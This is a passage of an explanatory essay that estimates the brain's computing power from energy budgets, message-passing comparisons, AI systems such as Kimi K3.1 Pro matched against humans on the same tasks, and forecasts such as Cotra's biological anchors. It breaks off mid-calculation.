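The parts of the brain that researchers have measured use far more energy per bit than Landauer's minimum. Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998), in *The metabolic cost of neural information*, studied cells in the blowfly's eye and found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit. At those rates, 20 watts could handle about 5×10^13 to 5×10^16 bits per second. This range is close to the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith got by counting synaptic events, but it supports that estimate only loosely, because the cells belonged to a fly and transmitting a bit is not the same as performing a FLOP.

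A spike in the human cortex is even less efficient. It uses about 2.4×10^9 molecules of ATP, enough energy to erase nearly 10^11 bits, and Wolpert described it as very complicated machinery for passing on a single bit. Sandberg reached a similar result from a study of simple model neurons, which lose about one bit of information per spike. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, they lose 10^11 bits per second, and erasing that many bits should take less than a billionth of a watt.

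The brain spends much of its energy moving information. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimate that the human cortex uses only 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Applying Landauer's limit to the 0.1 watts gives 3×10^19 erasures per second, 200 times fewer than for the brain's full 20 watts. Levy and Calvert also estimate that the cortex computes 10^8 times less efficiently than the ideal.

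The energy split between computation and communication depends on where one draws the line, and Levy and Calvert drew it differently from earlier researchers. One earlier energy budget that Carlsmith cites assigns 44 percent of the cortex's energy to processes at synapses. Counting all of that as computation would lower the limit by only about half.

Computer chips also use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. A V100 uses about a billion times the minimum for each FLOP. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists a newer Nvidia chip, the R200, at 2.5×10^13 4-bit operations per joule, so each operation uses about 14 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Sharma also describes the brain as between 1.5 and 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI hardware. But that comparison calculates the brain's efficiency by dividing an assumed 10^15 to 10^17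 FLOP/s by 20 watts, so it can't help establish how many FLOP/s would match the brain.

The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar assumption in 2015 when he wrote that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half the power humanity uses. Sandberg worked backwards from the energy use of ordinary computers and found that Krauss must have assumed about 4×10^20 operations per second, more than most published estimates. With a lower estimate for the brain, the same reasoning would have given a much lower power requirement.

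### Merkle's count of nerve impulses

Merkle used energy to estimate how many operations the brain actually performs. He divided its power by the energy of one basic operation, for which he chose moving a spike one millimetre along an axon. A fatty sheath called myelin insulates many axons except at small gaps about a millimetre apart, and the spike jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor, and the neuron then has to recharge it:

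½ × 9×10^-13 farads × (0.11 volts)² = 5×10^-15 joules

10 watts ÷ 5×10^-15 joules = 2×10^15 jumps per second

Merkle put the brain's total consumption at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10 because not all of it goes on useful computation. To convert jumps into synaptic events, he needed the distance a signal travels between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses at a millisecond each, and the signal covers about 100 millimetres in that time. He therefore assumed one synapse per millimetre, which gives 2×10^15 synaptic events per second. Combining this with his other methods, he estimated a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

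The distance between synapses is the weakest part of Merkle's calculation. The route from the eye to the back of the brain shows how many synapses a signal crosses in sequence, but each axon also branches and reaches thousands of synapses at once. Merkle's result is still close to one by Karlheinz Meier that Sandberg describes. Meier allowed 10^-10 joules for each spike and 10^-14 for each synaptic event. At those rates, 10^11 spikes per second use 10 watts and 10^15 synaptic events per second use another 10, which accounts for all of the brain's 20 watts.

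Both calculations assume that a large part of the brain's energy is available for signals. Lennie's more detailed budget leaves much less, enough for only about 5×10^13 synaptic events a second in the cortex. By that budget, Merkle's figure is about 40 times too high, although he considered it an upper limit and thought it unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

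In computers, too, moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2×10^-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by how fast they pass messages. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the measure used in a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The test gives a computer a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and times how quickly it can explore the network outwards from a starting point. A brain can't take the test, but AI Impacts treats its neurons as points, its synapses as edges, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal:

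1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 Hz = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

Sequoia, the supercomputer with the highest score in 2014, scored 2.3×10^13 TEPS, which is within the brain's estimated range. A point in the test's network has 32 edges on average, while a neuron has thousands. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference, because search time depends mainly on the total number of edges. The brain's network may even be easier to handle if more of its connections are local.

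AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) converts this range to FLOP/s. The group had found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s across eight supercomputers, or about 530 FLOP/s for each edge traversed per second. If the same ratio holds for brains, the brain's communication corresponds to about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts presents its communication estimate as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation, but its count of traversed edges per second is the number of synaptic events per second. Converting that count to FLOP/s amounts to assuming 530 FLOP per synaptic event, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The 530 figure comes from the design of supercomputers and uses no information about neurons.

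AI Impacts did not investigate whether the ratio applies to brains, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Engineers created Graph 500 because they thought supercomputers had become much better at arithmetic than at moving data. Much of a machine's arithmetic capacity may sit idle during the test, so the ratio reflects the FLOP/s installed in the machine rather than the FLOP/s needed to handle the messages. The ratio also changes over time. Christiano told Carlsmith that older processors did less computation per unit of communication than current graphics processors do.

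Christiano made a similar comparison between the brain and a V100, using rough estimates of how many bytes the brain moves each second. He reasoned that if two computers are about equally good in one respect, one should guess that they are about equally good in others. The V100 moves more data than the brain does by his estimates, so the brain's computing power might be 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The answer depends heavily on which resource one compares, as scaling the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s by each of Carlsmith's figures shows:

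| Resource compared | V100 | Human brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3×10^11 bytes per second | 10^9 bytes per second | 3×10^11 |
| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts | 7×10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes per second | 10^11 bytes per second | 10^13 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 3×10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 |

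The implied figures differ by up to seven orders of magnitude, although they all come from comparing the same brain with the same chip. Carlsmith did not check the communication estimates and puts little weight on them.

Christiano's figures may be more useful for testing very high estimates. Brains evolved with limited energy and space to divide between computing and communicating. If the brain did the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s while moving 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons, it would perform a billion FLOP for every byte, compared with about 100 on a V100. An animal with such a brain would probably have benefited from less computing machinery and more wiring. The argument fails if computation inside a neuron takes so little energy and space that reducing it would not have freed enough for much more wiring.

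## Comparing AI systems with the brain on the same tasks

If an AI system does a task as well as people do using a known amount of computation, then that amount is enough for the task. This holds however the brain does the task, so nobody has to count synapses or settle what dendrites contribute. Moravec reasoned this way about the retina, and AI systems now match people at a much wider range of tasks.

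For most of AI's history, each system performed only one task, so researchers had to estimate what share of the brain people use for that task and then scale up to the whole brain.

### An image classifier and the visual cortex

Carlsmith made an estimate of this kind from EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label is among its five best guesses about 95 percent of the time, and at least one person has scored 94.9 percent on a similar test. Classifying an image takes about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes:

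10^9 FLOP × 10 images per second = 10^10 FLOP/s

The visual cortex, which has perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, is the brain's closest match to networks that classify images. Networks trained only for this task predict the activity of neurons there surprisingly well. In monkeys, one such network accounted for 51.6 percent of the explainable variance in the activity of V1, an early visual area, and others reached about 50 percent in later areas. Researchers have also used a network to design images that made some of these neurons fire faster than they naturally do.

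But the visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, V1 neurons also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze. In the monkey study, the image accounted for more than 15 percent of the variance in only about half of the recorded neurons, and for about 28 percent on average in those. That gives a rough figure for how much of V1's activity the network captures:

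½ of neurons × 28% due to the image × 50% predicted by the network = 7%

A model that predicts 7 percent of the activity does not necessarily perform 7 percent of the computation. For the share of the computation, Carlsmith used a range from 1 percent of the primary visual cortex (V1) to 10 percent of the whole visual cortex.

Carlsmith also had to allow for what the classifier does worse than a person. It takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while the retina has about a million output cells, which might justify a factor of 10. Classifiers' performance also drops by 40 to 45 percent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs chosen to remove the usual clues from background and viewpoint. BiT-L, a network that does better on ObjectNet, takes about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. For his high case, Carlsmith used a factor of 1,000, which he admits he more or less made up.

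| Case | Share of the brain classifying images | Extra computation to match people | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

These results cover nearly the same range as his count of synaptic events, but the spread comes entirely from guesses, because every row starts from the same 10^10 FLOP/s. Choosing a different program would also change the results. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture as well as naming them, takes 300 times as much computation per image.

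Asking what share of the brain an AI system automates may not be meaningful. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He concludes only that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is probably not far too low. An estimate well above 10^17 would require assuming that the classifier has only about a thousandth of the computing power needed to do 1 percent of V1's work.

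### Speech and translation

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s. He compared the fraction of the machine that a task would occupy with the fraction of the brain that people use for the same task.

One of Drexler's examples was Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu that transcribes speech about as accurately as people do. It needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker, a millionth of the capacity of a 10^15 FLOP/s machine. Drexler judged that people use at least a thousandth of the brain for this task. If the share is a thousandth, the machine has the capacity of 1,000 brains. Google's translation system needed 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second. Drexler put the human share at 1 percent, which makes the machine equal to 100 brains. Dividing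 each program's FLOP/s by the share of the brain used for the same task gives an estimate for one whole brain, 10^12 FLOP/s from speech recognition and 10^13 FLOP/s from translation.

He also compared vision systems with the brain and concluded that the machine has at least ten times a brain's capacity. AI Impacts summarises the result as a "basic functional capacity" below 10^15 FLOP/s.

Drexler's figures for the share of the brain each task uses are judgements, like Carlsmith's, but his conclusion would hold even if they were far off. The speech comparison would imply that the brain needs more than 10^15 FLOP/s only if transcribing speech used less than a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons. Kurzweil estimates that the regions that locate sounds contain about a thousand times that many.

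A more serious problem is that the programs did only part of what the brain does. A person who listens to a sentence also understands it, remembers it and thinks of a reply. Deep Speech 2 only transcribed it, so crediting the program with all the brain activity involved in listening makes the estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain too low. Drexler also had to assume that the rest of the brain's work takes no more computation per neuron than transcription does. In 2019 no program could plan a project or debug a large piece of software, so he could not check this assumption for the tasks people find hardest.

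### What a current language model uses

A single language model can now do many of those tasks, so researchers can compare its computing power with a person's performance without guessing what share of the brain each task uses.

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. The active parameters can be a small part of the total, because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token.

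The calculation is only possible for models whose developers publish the number of active parameters. One of the strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Moonshot made it by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, further training without changing its size. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*, a page by a company that tests AI models, puts K3's active parameters at 104 billion, and K3.1 Pro should have the same number. The company measured the new model's speed at 77 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That gives:

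2 × 1.04×10^11 parameters × 77 tokens per second = 1.6×10^13 FLOP/s

This is close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about a sixtieth of his median of 10^15. A single V100 could do six times the arithmetic required. Storing the model is harder, because at one byte per parameter it would fill the memory of about 90 V100s. Even so, it has 36 to 360 times fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

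The result depends on how fast the model has to run. Moonshot also sells a version that runs two to three times faster, which needs 3×10^13 to 5×10^13 FLOP/s to give answers of the same quality. At three tokens a second, roughly the pace of speech, the model would need 6×10^11 FLOP/s.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the most capable models available. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index at its release, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. The index combines ten tests, including programming, writing scientific code, physics problems, long office tasks and *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions, many of them in mathematics.

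An index score ranks models against one another and does not show where a model equals a person. It also changes with the tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, which uses a newer version of the index, gives the same model 46. Still, K3.1 Pro ranks near the top, which suggests that the leading abilities of 2026 do not depend on closed models secretly using vastly more computation to run. Prices support this, since K3.1 Pro costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Prices reflect profit margins and much else, but a company could hardly charge only twice as much for a model that used a thousand times the arithmetic.

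### Counting the whole task

Current models often write a lot before they answer, working through a problem step by step or using other software and reading the results. FLOP/s alone can therefore mislead, because a slow model that writes for an hour uses more computation than a fast one that answers at once. A better measure is the total FLOP a task takes, divided by the time a person would need for it.

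Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that in AA-Briefcase, a test of long office work, Kimi K3 wrote an average of 120,000 tokens per task over 83 turns. The table gives the arithmetic for this and other amounts of output, at 2.1×10^11 FLOP per token.

| Output | Tokens | Total FLOP | Time on a machine of 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second of K3.1 Pro | 77 | 1.6×10^13 | 0.02 seconds |
| One AA-Briefcase task, by K3 | 120,000 | 2.5×10^16 | 25 seconds |
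| One hour of K3.1 Pro | 280,000 | 6×10^16 | 1 minute |
| All ten tests in the index, by K3.1 Pro | 150 million | 3×10^19 | 9 hours |

If a person would take an hour to do an office task of this kind, the model's 2.5×10^16 FLOP would average 7×10^12 FLOP/s over that hour. In the last row, the model needed as much computation to write all its answers to the index's ten tests as a brain equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s would use in nine hours, which is too little time for anyone to complete the tests.

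These totals leave out the computation used for reading. At every turn, the model has to take account of the documents it has seen and its own earlier work. If that comes to 60,000 tokens on average and the model reprocesses all of it at each of the 83 turns, it would read about 5 million tokens and use 10^18 FLOP, 40 times as much as for writing. Spread over an hour, that is 3×10^14 FLOP/s. In practice, companies store the results of earlier reading and reuse them. Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro could reuse 99 percent of its input in long sessions, which avoids most of this computation but requires memory to store the results.

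The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter also omits the computation that relates each new token to earlier ones. In most models this computation grows with the length of the text, so the true figure could be noticeably higher for very long documents.

Some systems run many copies of a model at once, or have it attempt a problem repeatedly and keep the best answer. All of that computation counts, including the failed attempts. About 60 copies of K3.1 Pro running at once would use 10^15 FLOP/s. If they took an hour to do what one person does in a 40-hour week, their computation averaged over those 40 hours would be only 2.5×10^13 FLOP/s.

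Newer models also tend to use more arithmetic per task. Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from Moonshot, generated 42,000 tokens per AA-Briefcase task. If K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, as its predecessors do, K3 uses about nine times as much arithmetic per task. K3's larger size and its longer output each account for a factor of roughly three.

### What the models leave out

An AI system's success at a task sets an upper limit on the computing power required for that task only. K3.1 Pro takes in text and images and produces text, so the computing power it uses is no evidence of how much is needed to catch a ball or sew up a wound. Robots remain well behind people at much physical work. Carlsmith suggests that tasks such as neurosurgery and calligraphy may depend heavily on the cerebellum, which some cognitive tasks may hardly need. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports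 describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, though other researchers dispute this.

Machines' poorer performance at physical work does not show that such work needs more FLOP/s. A robot may fail because its fingers are clumsy, its sensors are poor or its developers have too few examples to train it on. An AI system's success is more informative, because it shows that the system's computation is enough for the task. Physical work does impose a stricter time limit. A model may give an excellent answer to a physics problem after reasoning for half an hour, but a machine that catches a falling glass must finish all of its computation in a fraction of a second.

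Tests can also make a system look closer to people than it is. EfficientNet-B2 matched people on one set of photographs but fell short of them on the photographs in ObjectNet. A network that did better on ObjectNet, though still imperfectly, used about 100 times as much computation. If language models have gaps of the same size, closing them could raise the figure of 1.6×10^13 FLOP/s to about 10^15, Carlsmith's median.

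A brain also learns by changing its synapses all the time, whereas K3.1 Pro's parameters stay fixed while it works. The model can use anything in the last million tokens, about 1,500 pages, but it has no lasting memory of a job beyond that unless it or its user keeps notes. Someone who spends a year in a job learns things that would not fit in that window.

Continuous learning need not take much computation. Developers usually estimate that training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model, so updating K3.1 Pro after every token would take about 5×10^13 FLOP/s. But nobody knows whether this simple method would let it learn a job as a person does without damaging what it learned before. Methods that do may need more computation, and current models don't show how much.

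A model's ability to run on little computing power may also depend on heavy training. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 3×10^24 FLOP, enough to run the finished model at 50 tokens a second for 30,000 years. Further training can also improve a model without making it larger. Huxiu reports that K3.1 Pro scores about 11 points higher than K3 on the index, though both use the same amount of arithmetic per token.

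In the extreme case, a system could look up the right response in a giant table covering every possible situation. This would take almost no arithmetic, but the table would need an absurd amount of memory and of work to fill in. Language models are far from this extreme, since they solve problems that were not in their training data, but they do store a great deal of knowledge that they would otherwise have to work out. Drexler answered that even a very large amount of training computation can be shared among any number of copies.

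### How much this lowers the high estimates

These gaps make it unsafe to conclude that 1.6×10^13 FLOP/s is enough for everything a human mind can do, but they do much less to support the highest estimates. If the brain's cognitive tasks required 10^21 FLOP/s, K3.1 Pro would be writing software, answering hard academic questions and carrying out long office tasks with less than a ten-millionth of the necessary computing power. Anyone who defends that figure has to explain why the tasks that models can do need so little computing power and the remaining ones need so much. That was easy when the tasks models could do included only speech and image recognition, because those might have been unusually simple. It gets harder as models take on work that people train for years to do.

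Current models don't rule out that the remaining abilities, such as learning on the job, all depend on some mechanism that takes an enormous amount of computation. But that mechanism would have to account for a factor of more than ten million, while a model can adjust every active parameter after every token with only three times the arithmetic. In 2020 Carlsmith gave a probability below 10 percent that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The models of 2025 and 2026 are a good reason to lower that probability for cognitive tasks.

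These comparisons are weaker evidence against a figure like 10^15. The brain moves a body, sees, and learns while it thinks, and K3.1 Pro does only part of this, so it would not be surprising if the brain used 60 times as much computation. It would also not be surprising if the brain spent much of its computation on work that a well-designed program can avoid.

Comparing AI systems with the brain on the same tasks doesn't change how much computing power brain emulation needs. If a faithful copy has to track ion channels along every dendrite, it will take 10^21 FLOP/s or more, even if a different kind of program can do the same work with far less.

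## How forecasters have used and weighted the estimates

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when computers will match people, what such computers will cost, and how many artificial minds the world could run. These predictions depend heavily on the estimate they start from, so it helps to know which assumptions change that estimate most.

### Changing one assumption at a time

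Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses, each synapse receives an average of one spike a second, and a computer needs one FLOP to reproduce the effect of each spike. Matching the brain then takes 10^14 FLOP/s. Each row below changes one of these assumptions or adds detail, and keeps everything else the same.

| Change to the baseline | FLOP/s | Factor | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 synapses | 10^15 | 10 | Uncertain measurement |
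| Firing rate of 0.1 Hz | 10^13 | 0.1 | Uncertain measurement |
| Firing rate of 100 Hz | 10^16 | 100 | Measurement, now ruled out |
| 100 FLOP per synaptic event | 10^16 | 100 | Open scientific question |
| Updating every synapse every millisecond | 10^17 | 1,000 | Open scientific question, or only a programming choice |
| Izhikevich's model for each neuron | 1.4×10^15 | 14 | Open scientific question |
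| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for each neuron | 1.2×10^17 | 1,200 | Open scientific question |
| Branch-ELM network for each cortical neuron | 3×10^17 | 3,000 | Open scientific question |
| Seven-layer network for each cortical neuron | 3×10^20 | 3×10^6 | Open scientific question |
| Ion channels along every dendrite | 10^21 to 10^23 | 10^7 to 10^9 | Different target (emulation) |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^11 | Different target (emulation) |
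| Single molecules | 10^43 | 10^29 | Different target (emulation) |

Uncertainty about synapse counts and firing rates contributes least to the disagreement between estimates, because plausible values change the total by only a factor of ten in either direction. Bostrom's firing rate of 100 Hz would raise the total a hundredfold, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to fire that often.

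The open scientific questions can raise the total by a factor of 14 or of three million. Even the larger factor is weaker evidence about neurons than it seems, because the seven-layer network takes a thousand times more arithmetic than Branch-ELM to imitate the same simulated rat cell about equally well.

Multiplying the rows together would overstate the total. If a program updates every synapse every millisecond, the firing rate no longer affects how much computing it needs. Allowing 100 FLOP per update would count some work twice, because the 100 FLOP already cover a spike's effect over many milliseconds. For 10^15 synapses, this mistake gives 10^20 FLOP/s, a million times the baseline.

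The largest factors come from changing the target, so better measurements of synapses would not bring those figures any closer to the baseline.

### Dates for matching hardware

The earliest forecasts compared a single estimate of the brain's computing power with a graph of computer speeds. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts that in 1988 Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010 and AI to match people at around the same time. The hardware arrived slightly sooner than he expected, since the Blue Gene machine that simulated part of the cortex in 2006 already had that speed. In 1998, after raising his estimate for the brain to 10^14, he predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. By 2020, a V100 GPU offered 10^14 FLOP/s for around $10,000.

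Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, at 2×10^16 operations per second. He was too optimistic about the price. Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, the H100, could do at most 4×10^15 low-precision operations per second. A machine with eight of them exceeded Kurzweil's figure but cost about $349,000, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023).

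Both men knew that fast hardware would need suitable software. Moravec called computing power "the pacing factor for AI", and Kurzweil wrote a chapter on software. Moravec seems to have underestimated how long the software would take. A leading language model of 2026 runs at about 10^13 FLOP/s, the speed he named in 1988, but developers needed many more years and a great deal of training computation to create one.

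### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith gave probabilities for how much computing power is enough, but did not predict a date. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives a probability below 10 percent that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He therefore gives less than a 50 percent chance that the requirement falls between those two figures.

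Joseph Carlsmith relied most on his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which he got by counting synaptic events and modelling neurons. He found the arguments that this range was too high stronger than the arguments that it was too low.

The probabilities are his personal judgement, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may not represent their fields. They were people willing to discuss the question, often recommended by someone he had already spoken to, and he thinks this probably favoured those sympathetic to low estimates. Open Philanthropy had asked the question because it wanted to know when AI might become very powerful, which also required an estimate of the computation needed for training.

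### From running a system to training one

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy. She started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16 for an AI model, because she judged that the designs of 2020 were less refined than the brain's. On her estimate, the model would use 10^16 FLOP to do what a person does in one second.

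Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, since larger models usually need more training data. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. She thought that 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough to keep up with a person, who speaks about 2.5 words a second and takes about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central figure was 3×10^14, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

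She then combined these figures in a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

*F* is the computation the model uses per second of experience, and *P* is its number of parameters. *H* is the "horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that runs a company might not get it for years. *K* and α describe how quickly the number of training examples needed grows with the model's size.

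Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called their length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates range from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 FLOP for long ones. At 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, even the lower figure corresponds to 10^15 seconds, or about 30 million years.

An error in the brain estimate can produce a larger error in the training estimate. In Cotra's method, a model that uses ten times as much computation per second also has ten times as many parameters. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the parameters (α = 1), the training computation rises a hundredfold. Starting from 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain instead of 10^15 would then raise the training estimate by four orders of magnitude.

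She also considered a much cheaper comparison, with the computation a person's brain does while growing up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 took more than that, about 3×10^24 FLOP. But a child is born with a brain whose structure and way of learning were shaped by evolution, and a developer may need a lot of extra computation to find something equally good.

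Allyn-Feuer and Sanders nonetheless prefer the lifetime comparison. They argue that the human genome contains only billions of bits, too few to pass on the results of a vast amount of earlier computation. Genome size is a weak guide to how much computation went into producing the genome, because finding a short program can take an enormous search. Their estimate for the brain, up to 10^21 FLOP/s, is also much higher than Cotra's, so the lifetime comparison gives them about 10^30 FLOP.

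Cotra's other comparisons include the computation done by evolution and a model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. According to the research group Epoch AI, she spread 90 percent of her probability across all her hypotheses and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that they are all much too low. After estimating how fast available computing power would grow, she gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors*.

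### Do brains and AI systems use computation in comparable ways?

Yudkowsky objects to forecasting AI from estimates of the brain's computing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that AI will match people once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either one computes.

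He also argues that a well-designed mind could use fewer operations than a brain. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once to work quickly. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. It can imitate a parallel process by doing the parts in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one. Some tasks may therefore take far more operations in a brain than on a chip. How many fewer operations AI needs depends on how much researchers know about building it, and he sees no way to infer that from biology.

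If a program that reproduces the brain's relevant work runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, then that much computing power is enough, even if another program could use less. The comparison with energy misses an important difference, because no similar argument shows that 20 watts is enough for a computer. Nobody knows how to build chips that do the same work on so little power. Yudkowsky's point about parallel processing is actually a reason to treat brain-based figures as upper limits, as Carlsmith does.

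His objection is stronger against predicting a date than against setting a latest one. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found her method useful for setting limits. If training a very large model by present methods would eventually produce transformative AI, then such AI should arrive once someone can afford that training, either by that route or by a cheaper one that nobody has thought of yet. In that case the method gives a rough latest date, and a breakthrough would only make the AI arrive sooner.

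In his essay, Yudkowsky answers a similar argument from an imagined speaker for Open Philanthropy, objecting that it depends on the large model working at all. In 2021 he expected GPT-type language models to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Models have since improved far beyond that, which supports Karnofsky on this part of the dispute, although developers have also changed how they train them.

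### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Many forecasters now think Cotra's median date of 2052 is too late, and she had moved it to 2040 by 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander found that her brain comparisons had caused little of the error. The highest and lowest comparisons largely cancelled out, and using only a human-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same date.

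The larger mistake was about algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that achieve the same results with less computation. Cotra assumed it would make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but the actual figure for leading AI models has been about 3. She based her assumption mainly on one study of image classifiers and admitted she had researched this part of her model least.

Alexander draws on a review by John Crox, who compared a later version of her model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. "Effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

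Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to the required computation as about twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute would cover that distance in about 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, the training requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to shift the date by the same ten years. An error of that size in the brain estimate is possible, but the growth rate deserves at least as much attention in a forecast this long.

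### How Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used Carlsmith's figures

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were much more pessimistic, partly because they used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, they put the probability of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4 percent. They define transformative AI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to mean at most $25 an hour.

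They report that Carlsmith's methods converge on about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s of computation "occurring in the human brain". Carlsmith gave no such range. The two numbers come from separate judgments, that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough and that the requirement probably doesn't exceed 10^21. A range starting at 10^15 therefore leaves out more than half of the probability he assigned. He was also estimating what a computer would need to do the brain's tasks, and he avoided claiming that any particular number of FLOP occurs in the brain.

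Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then argue that even 10^15 FLOP/s is far too low and raise the estimate to between 10^20 and 10^21. About three of the added orders of magnitude account for the complexity of neurons, because Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one cell. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say this network imitated data from living tissue, but it imitated a computer model of a cell. Using the smaller Branch-ELM network for every cortical neuron takes 3×10^17 FLOP/s, at least 300 times less than their estimate.

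They add another two orders of magnitude because a neuron could fire about 100 times a second and has to "decide" each time whether to do so. Carlsmith had already counted those decisions separately. There are also far fewer neurons than synapses, so all 10^11 neurons together make only 10^13 decisions a second. Multiplying the synaptic total by 100 is justified only if every synapse needs new arithmetic for every decision, even when it has received no spike.

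The choice of estimate has a dramatic effect on the cost of running a brain-equivalent system. They assume that an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and does 10^15 useful FLOP/s, which gives:
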